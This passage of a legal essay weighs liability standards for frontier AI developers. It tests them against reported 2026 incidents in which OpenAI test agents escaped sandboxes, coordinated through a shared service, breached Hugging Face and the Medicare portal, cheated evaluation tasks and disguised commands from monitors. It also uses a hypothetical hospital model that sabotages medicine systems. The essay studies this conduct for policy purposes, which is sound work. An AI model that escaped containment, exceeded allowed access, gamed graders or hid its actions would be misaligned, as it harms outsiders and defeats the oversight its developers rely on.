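| It had no choice about running the model | Excuse | Only if, for example, a government ordered it to |
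| The benefits were worth the risk | Justification | Completely, if true |
| A rival would have built the model anyway | Justification | Only if the developer's involvement reduced the total risk |

Commercial developers are rarely in the position of the blood authority, which had to keep supplying hospitals.

A developer can sometimes justify running a model without knowing exactly how large the risk is. Suppose a model that runs many hospitals' systems saves 500 lives a year, but each year has between a 0.01 and 5 per cent chance of causing a failure that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is between one and 500 lives a year, so the benefit is at least as large whatever the true chance is. If the model saved only 20 lives a year, running it would be worthwhile only if the chance was below 0.2 per cent, which the developer could not show.

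Who bears the risk matters, as well as how many lives are saved or lost. Patients who accept a small danger in return for better treatment have less to complain about than people endangered by a model that does nothing for them.

The developer is a poor judge of whether the risk is worth taking, because it receives the profits while other people bear most of the danger. A jury would be more impartial, and Australian juries already decide similar questions. Under section 5.4 of the Criminal Code, a person is reckless if they know of a substantial risk and it is unjustifiable to take it, and whether taking it is unjustifiable is a question of fact. But jurors would decide with hindsight, and a developer could not predict how they would judge a risk that experts cannot measure.

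A public authority can decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. British licensing rules generally let a person with epilepsy drive a car after a year without a seizure. The authorities tolerate a risk of a sudden disabling event of up to about 20 per cent a year for car drivers, but only about 2 per cent for drivers of lorries and buses, which can do more damage. Someone who follows these rules and still has a seizure at the wheel did nothing wrong by setting out, because an authority answerable to the public, rather than the driver, had decided how much danger other people should accept.

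Criminal lawyers in some European countries use a general doctrine of "permissible risk". *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (Sachoulidou, 2024) explains that, under this doctrine, the law permits some dangerous activities because they benefit society, so people must tolerate the risk that remains when everyone takes proper care. The doctrine would protect a developer that followed best available practice. But Sachoulidou notes that victims may have to tolerate some harms without redress. She also thinks this tolerance should be reconsidered if people can no longer trust the required precautions to work. Alignment testing may already be such a precaution, since models often recognise tests.

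Neither Britain nor Australia has decided how much risk from frontier models is permissible. A developer could argue that it may do whatever the law does not forbid, and that it would be unfair to convict it under a limit nobody had announced. This argument is good if the statute required only precautions, but weaker if the statute stated that the developer must also justify running the model.

Setting a limit in advance would require expertise that governments may lack. In the Australian Computer Society's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the society's chief executive asks where the trained people are in the government's plan.

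### Developers' warnings and the argument about rivals

Some people who build frontier models have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. In a social media post quoted by Mondaq, Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

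These statements make it hard for the companies to claim that they thought AI was safe. But they are weak evidence that a developer knew about a particular danger. Hubinger gave a personal estimate for AI as a whole, and someone can fear extinction without knowing that a certain agent might attack a hospital. A developer's own test results are better evidence of such knowledge.

A developer that accepted Hubinger's estimate would need an extraordinary justification. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10 per cent chance is about 1 per cent a year. If ten developers contributed equally, each would be responsible for about 0.1 per cent a year. With roughly eight billion people alive, the expected loss from each developer would be:

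0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million deaths a year

If courts held such warnings against companies, employees might stop giving them. Piper Alderman notes that the Australian review recommended exploring protections to support reporting of incidents and near misses. Similar protection for honest risk estimates would deprive prosecutors of evidence of what the company knew.

Developers often justify going ahead by arguing that a less careful rival would build the same system anyway. Courts do not normally accept this from a drug courier, even if the gang could easily have found someone else. The argument is stronger if the developer can show that its involvement makes everyone safer. Suppose that a rival's model has a 3 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the careful developer's has a 1 per cent chance. If the careful developer joins in and the rival carries on as before, the chance of at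 least one disaster rises to:

1 − (0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 4%

The careful developer reduces the total risk only if its presence cuts the rival's risk from 3 per cent to below about 2 per cent. It might do this by taking the rival's customers or developing safety methods that the rival adopts, but it might also increase the rival's risk by making the rival hurry. A developer could honestly but wrongly believe that it was making the world safer, and each of its competitors could believe the same about itself.

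### Whether a company can deserve blame

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations can be responsible for what they do because they can form judgements, recognise reasons and control their actions. For example, a developer's board might read the test results, debate the risk and vote to release the model. The company has then made a decision that people can criticise, even if no single director was entirely responsible for it. The objection that blaming the company is unfair may therefore make sense, even though a company has no feelings and cannot suffer guilt.

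Slabe argues that convicting a corporation still punishes people, because its shareholders may lose money and its officers risk their careers and reputations. A conviction can also hurt people who had no part in the decision. In 2002, a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The firm stopped auditing public companies, and most of its roughly 28,000 American employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then the firm had collapsed.

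By Hart's standard, those employees had no fair opportunity to avoid the loss. But large damages or civil penalties can also put innocent employees out of work, so this objection is not specific to criminal conviction. Slabe points out that after a conviction, a court can order a company to withdraw a model or to build a compliance programme under supervision. Such orders can protect the public without ruining the company.

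Slabe rejects strict criminal liability for AI developers, although he is sympathetic to strict liability in tort. One of his reasons is that the United States Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. He also argues that a conviction would carry less condemnation if courts convicted companies that were ready to prove they had done everything right. This is a strong argument against holding such companies strictly liable, but it does not show that a developer was right to run its model.

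He also fears that strict criminal liability would deter valuable work. He contrasts AI with transporting nuclear waste, which he thinks society could do less of without losing much. The contrast is less clear than he suggests, since nuclear power stations need someone to take their waste away. But he is right that convicting careful and careless companies alike could discourage the development of useful AI. He adds that a strict criminal offence would be politically difficult to pass.

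### Who should prove that the risk was justified

In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the House of Lords considered when it is fair to reverse the burden of proof. Sheldrake had been in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit, which is an offence unless the defendant proves there was no likelihood of his driving. The Lords upheld the reversed burden, partly because he was best placed to know whether he would have driven.

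In a case they decided at the same time, the Lords refused to put the same burden on a man accused of belonging to a terrorist organisation, an offence that carried up to ten years in prison. They held that he had only an evidential burden, which meant that he had to produce some evidence for his defence and the prosecution then had to disprove that defence beyond reasonable doubt.

The Supreme Court of Canada gave a further reason for reversing the burden in *R v Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), a false advertising case. Justice Cory argued that people who choose to enter a regulated business accept its conditions, which may include having to prove that they took care. The argument applies well to frontier AI developers, since nobody has to build a frontier model.

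In *Attorney General of Hong Kong v Lee Kwong-Kut* (1993), the Privy Council warned that if courts were too hostile to defences that the defendant must prove, legislatures might leave the defences out, which would not help defendants. This is a practical reason to tolerate putting the burden of proof on defendants, but it does not make that burden fair. If convicting a blameless company is unjust, it is still unjust when the company had a defence it couldn't prove.

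The usual reason for shifting the burden of proof to the company is that it holds the evidence. That reason applies to the developer's precautions, but not to a remaining risk that nobody can measure. Whichever side had to prove the size of that risk would probably lose.

An evidential burden would suit this issue better. The developer would have to produce its reasons, recorded before release, for thinking the benefits were worth the risk. The prosecution would then have to prove that no reasonable developer could have relied on those reasons. A developer that had never considered the question could not use the defence, but one that had made a careful judgement on poor evidence would usually escape conviction. This would still favour developers, because it is hard to prove that a judgement about an unmeasured risk was unreasonable.

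### Civil penalties and narrower offences

Civil penalties avoid much of the stigma that troubled Lord Reid and Simester. A regulator could fine a developer for running a model that was too risky without branding it a criminal. But if a penalty carries no blame, the company may treat it as a cost of doing business. *A Fine Is a Price* (Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, 2000) found that more parents collected their children late after Israeli day-care centres began fining them for it, and that the number did not fall when the centres dropped the fine. The fine was small, so the study does not show that a penalty of hundreds of millions of pounds would fail to deter an AI company.

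A legislature could instead reserve conviction for gross departures from proper care, as Lord Reid suggested for some offences. Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 requires the prosecution to prove that an organisation's conduct fell far below what one could reasonably expect of it. Section 5.5 of Australia's Criminal Code similarly defines negligence as conduct that falls so far short of reasonable care, and creates so high a risk, that it deserves criminal punishment.

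This standard would nearly always protect a developer that followed best available practice. A court could still convict a developer that ran an obviously dangerous model with excellent safeguards, because the decision to run it could itself be grossly negligent. The court could not convict a developer whose decision was only slightly unreasonable, so civil penalties would have to deal with that case.

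Parliament could also create an offence of unjustified deployment, which would apply whether or not any harm followed. Suppose 100 developers each run a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and none has a good reason for taking the risk. On average, one of the models will cause a disaster. An offence of unjustified deployment would cover all 100 developers, whereas a failure-to-prevent offence would cover only the developer of that model, even though the other 99 made the same choice.

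Sachoulidou discusses an offence of this type, which would punish someone for releasing an AI system with unlimited capacity to learn and without sufficient safeguards. Prosecutors would not have to prove that a particular decision caused a particular harm, which can be difficult when many people contributed to a system. But she doubts whether the offence would encourage innovation and warns that it could criminalise too much. The offence would not cover a developer who used the best available safeguards, unless its drafters specified that safeguards are insufficient when the remaining risk is too high.

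If a jury had to decide whether deployment was justified, developers would again not know in advance what the law allowed. A licensing law could instead make it an offence to deploy a model without approval. Strict liability would be easier to defend for that offence, because a developer can always avoid committing it by waiting for approval. Slabe accepts strict liability for releasing a model without a required audit.

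## One set of incidents judged under each standard

In June and July 2026, during OpenAI's own testing, its agents broke into systems belonging to the Australian government and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No court has ruled on either intrusion. Suppose prosecutors charged OpenAI with failing to prevent each one, under a law that covers internal use of a model and treats unauthorised access to other people's computers as a specified harm.

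### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Agents running on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release, carried out most of the attack. Other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It had also left out the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that it uses for customers.

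Each agent was supposed to work alone, in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared a service for installing software, which could reach the internet. Agents used it to leave one another messages and then to get onto the internet themselves through previously unknown flaws. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

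METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most a few per cent of the total.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out the answers by cheating but expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained that way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

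OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, staff discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they had found. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

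Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

The account of the warnings comes from OpenAI itself. METR's investigators spent six days at the company, looked almost entirely at events from 7 July onwards, and did not check OpenAI's report. The admissions are credible because they count against the company, but a prosecutor would want to know whether there had been other warnings.

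### The Medicare portal

The Medicare intrusion happened earlier but took longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. The portal held aggregated figures, not patients' records. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes the Prime Minister as saying that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" when the portal tried to block it.

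OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days after learning of the intrusion and 83 days after it happened. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff did not see it for almost 36 hours.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October. He said that the response was "not good enough" and that it is better to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

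A prosecution looks unlikely. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the agent broke no current law. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge quoted by Jose and Thomas, thinks policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorised access. Those laws would be hard to apply here, because they generally require a person who meant to gain access, and OpenAI says its models did things it had not intended.

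### Ordinary precautions and alignment

OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. A court would have to separate the two, because OpenAI could have corrected some of its mistakes without any new science.

A court might well excuse the isolation failure in May, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and the agents got out through flaws nobody had reported. It would be less forgiving about July, when OpenAI had just seen evidence of a takeover of the shared service and put a rebuilt version back within reach of the same kind of agents.

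The monitoring failure is clearer, because OpenAI had a relevant tool and did not use it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company was already monitoring models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That may overstate how well the monitors it had in July would have done, because OpenAI has expanded the system since then and knew what to look for when it made the estimate.

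A late report cannot cause an intrusion that has already happened, so OpenAI's 29-day delay would be better treated as a breach of a separate duty to report. Its slow discovery of the Medicare intrusion is relevant to the Hugging Face charge, though. If OpenAI had found that intrusion within a few days, it would have known before restarting the tests on 7 July that its agents might attack outsiders.

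The alignment failure was what the agents did once they could reach other people's systems. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, an agent received a high reward after exploiting a flaw to copy a program it was meant to recreate. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had increased as training went on.

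Nobody knows how to remove such a tendency reliably, but OpenAI could have made it less likely to matter. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI could have left them out, though it would then not have learned whether a new model could solve them. It could also have given the agents an acceptable way to stop, and it is now training its models to stop this way.

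### Verdicts on the real facts

| Standard | Hugging Face | Medicare | The fact it turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable procedures | Very likely guilty | Probably guilty | OpenAI restarted the July tests without reasoning monitors, days after the takeover. In June it ran an agent without its usual safeguards, weeks after staff had seen forbidden internet access |
| Best available practice | Guilty | Probably guilty | OpenAI had better safeguards and did not use them |
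| Development risks defence | The defence fails | The defence probably fails | OpenAI's own records from May showed agents evading their restrictions |
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusions |
| Requirement not to deploy | Not guilty if the rule covers only public release; guilty if it covers internal tests and OpenAI had no licence | The same | Whether the rule covers internal use |

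OpenAI's best argument that its procedures were reasonable is that it investigated the alerts, repaired the service and reported the flaw to the company that made the software. The July agents then found a different flaw. The scale of what followed was also hard to foresee. One of the outside investigators, an expert in AI risk, published a personal essay in Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If an expert was surprised, a jury might sympathise with OpenAI's staff.

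But it would be enough for the prosecution to show that a careful company would have kept the tests stopped, or watched them closely, until it understood how agents had gained control of the service. The prosecution would not need to show that OpenAI should have expected 700 agents to attack together.

Hindsight could make the decision of 27 June look worse than it was, since a busy security team sees many false alarms. Hindsight matters less for the restart on 7 July because staff already had evidence of a serious compromise. The prosecution could also name the missing precaution and show that OpenAI already had it, so the company would probably lose even if the standard were proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Medicare verdict is less certain. OpenAI would have to explain why that agent could reach government websites without the safeguards that customers' agents had.

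Under best available practice, OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filters that block hacking, because it wanted to measure the most that its models could do. It had no such reason to leave out monitoring, which would not have changed the measurement. It is less clear whether OpenAI should have kept its standard instructions for customers. It later found that these instructions and the software around the model could cut the tendency to compromise systems by a factor of more than 100, but they might also have stopped the model from showing its full ability.

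The development risks defence would fail on the English reading, under which knowledge of the general danger is enough to defeat it. By the end of May, agents had reached the internet without permission and had used other people's Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI could not rely on the fact that nobody knew about the particular software flaws, just as the blood authority could not rely on the fact that nobody could tell which bags carried the virus. The defence would probably fail on the Dutch reading too, because OpenAI later found the model's tendency by reviewing its training records, so someone could have discovered it by looking earlier.

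Strict liability is the simplest standard to apply, but no existing rule clearly imposes it for these intrusions. The American rule on abnormally dangerous activities covers physical harm, and the intrusions did far less damage than the Future of Life Institute's model bill requires for liability. If a statute did cover them, Hugging Face could recover the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, while Australia would recover mainly the cost of its response.

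A licensing law for internal tests might not have been enough to prevent either intrusion. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, so a regulator could well have approved it in April. The law would have prevented the Hugging Face attack only if it had also required OpenAI to report what it found on 5 July and wait for permission to restart.

### The same charge against a careful developer

Sound isolation would have prevented both intrusions, so a harder case is a model that needs dangerous access to do its work. Suppose a developer runs a model that manages the computers of a group of hospitals and can reach no other systems. Monitors follow its reasoning and actions, and staff can shut it down within seconds. Outside evaluators have run the best known tests and found no problem. The model then disables the systems that deliver medicines, and patients die before anyone can intervene. Nothing in its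 tests or reasoning had suggested it would do this.

| Standard | Likely verdict | The fact it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable procedures | Uncertain | Whether the benefits justified a risk that nobody could measure, and who has to prove it |
| Best available practice | Not guilty | Nobody could have run the model there more safely |
| Development risks defence | The defence fails if this kind of behaviour was known, and succeeds if it was new | How specific the knowledge has to be |
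| Strict liability | Liable | The model caused the deaths |
| Requirement not to deploy | Guilty without a licence; normally not guilty with one | Whether a regulator approved the use |

The standards of reasonable procedures and best available practice both counted against OpenAI because it had missed precautions it could have taken. This developer missed none, so the standard of best available practice protects it completely. A court applying the standard of reasonable procedures still has to consider the decision to run the model. The developer's strongest evidence would be that the hospitals' old software and human operators had caused more deaths each year than the model plausibly would. If the model only saved money, the outcome might depend on who has the burden of proof.

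Under the development risks defence, the developer would probably lose if the model had committed sabotage, which is a known danger, and would win only if the behaviour was of a new kind. This can give an odd result, because the families of patients killed by the model's misbehaviour would receive compensation only if that kind of misbehaviour was already known.

The developer would also have to prove that its tests had produced no warning, rather than a warning that nobody noticed. OpenAI's case is the second kind, because its records contained evidence of misbehaviour for weeks before anyone understood it. The two would be hard to tell apart at trial. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts from a few days of activity and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them, although it describes those agents as often unreliable.

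Records can also be misleading. METR found that agents disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders read. Both may be right, since they studied different records. But the case for reversing the burden of proof is weaker if the model can alter the evidence the company holds.

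The hospital case is hypothetical, but the Hugging Face attack may have been unusually easy to monitor. The agents were very explicit in their reasoning about what they were doing, and OpenAI's monitors rely partly on such reasoning. GPT-6 Astra is already harder to monitor, and more incidents could resemble the hospital case as this trend continues.

### What each standard achieves

Strict liability compensates victims best in both versions. Hugging Face and the patients' families would be entitled to payment without having to argue about how good the developer's precautions were. A product liability rule with the development risks defence would cover most known kinds of misbehaviour, although a company like Hugging Face would receive nothing under the European rule. Neither best available practice nor a licensing law compensates anyone by itself. A criminal court may be able to order compensation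 after a conviction, but that would leave the families with nothing if the hospital developer were acquitted.

The test of reasonable procedures is the most accurate basis for condemnation. Convicting OpenAI under it would justly condemn the company for continuing to run agents that had already escaped its controls. In the hospital case, a court applying the same test would convict the developer only if the developer should not have run the model. A court applying the standard of best available practice would convict OpenAI too, but could never convict a developer for taking an outrageous risk with excellent safeguards. Strict liability treats OpenAI and the careful developer alike, so a conviction would not show whether a developer was to blame. A conviction for a licensing offence condemns a developer for defying the regulator, which is wrong even if the model turns out to be harmless.

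The standards prevent harm at different points. Reasonable procedures and best available practice would both have given OpenAI a strong reason to turn on its monitors. Neither does much to prevent harm from the hospital model once the developer has taken every precaution, though a developer unsure it could justify the risk might hold the model back. Strict liability makes the developer count the expected deaths as a cost, but only up to what it can pay. Of the five standards, only a licensing law has someone other than the developer decide whether to release the hospital model before it can kill anyone. A cautious regulator might also block a model that would have saved lives.

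The development risks defence does little to prevent harm in the real cases. In the hospital case, it gives developers a reason to look for known dangers, but it spares them from paying for harm caused by new ones, which are the hardest to find.

### Combining the standards

Two standards contradict each other only if they lead to different answers to the same question, for the same legal consequence. If a statute makes following best available practice a complete defence, a court cannot also convict a developer that followed it on the ground that the remaining risk was too high. Likewise, in a claim for damages, a developer cannot be both excused for undiscoverable dangers, as under the development risks defence, and liable for them, as under strict liability. Parliament would have to decide whether developers or victims should bear the cost of harm from undiscoverable dangers.

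The law can, without contradiction, make a developer pay damages without proof of fault but convict it only if it was at fault. Parliament could therefore combine a licence for dangerous uses, strict liability for the harm, and a criminal offence with a defence of reasonable procedures. The developer would then have to follow at least the best available practice, but doing so would not be a complete defence.

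| Case | Damages | Conviction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, for restarting the tests without adequate precautions |
| Hospital model with a licence | Yes | No, if the developer kept to the conditions and withheld nothing |
| Hospital model without a licence | Yes | Yes, for running it without approval |

A licence should stop a jury from reopening the regulator's decision, but it should not excuse a developer that broke the conditions or ignored new warnings. Under that rule, a licence granted to OpenAI in April would not have protected the company's decision to restart in July. A large fine could leave a developer with too little money to compensate victims, so a statute should put victims' claims first.

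Reporting duties are harder to reconcile with prosecution, since a company's reports can become evidence against it. HeadTopics reports that Australia is expected to give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time, although how long they will have is still unclear. OpenAI would have a good claim to that protection in the Hugging Face case, because it informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Its claim in the Medicare case would be weak if the reporting period were shorter than 29 days. The protection might not extend to damages, so a company that reported promptly could still have to pay for the harm.
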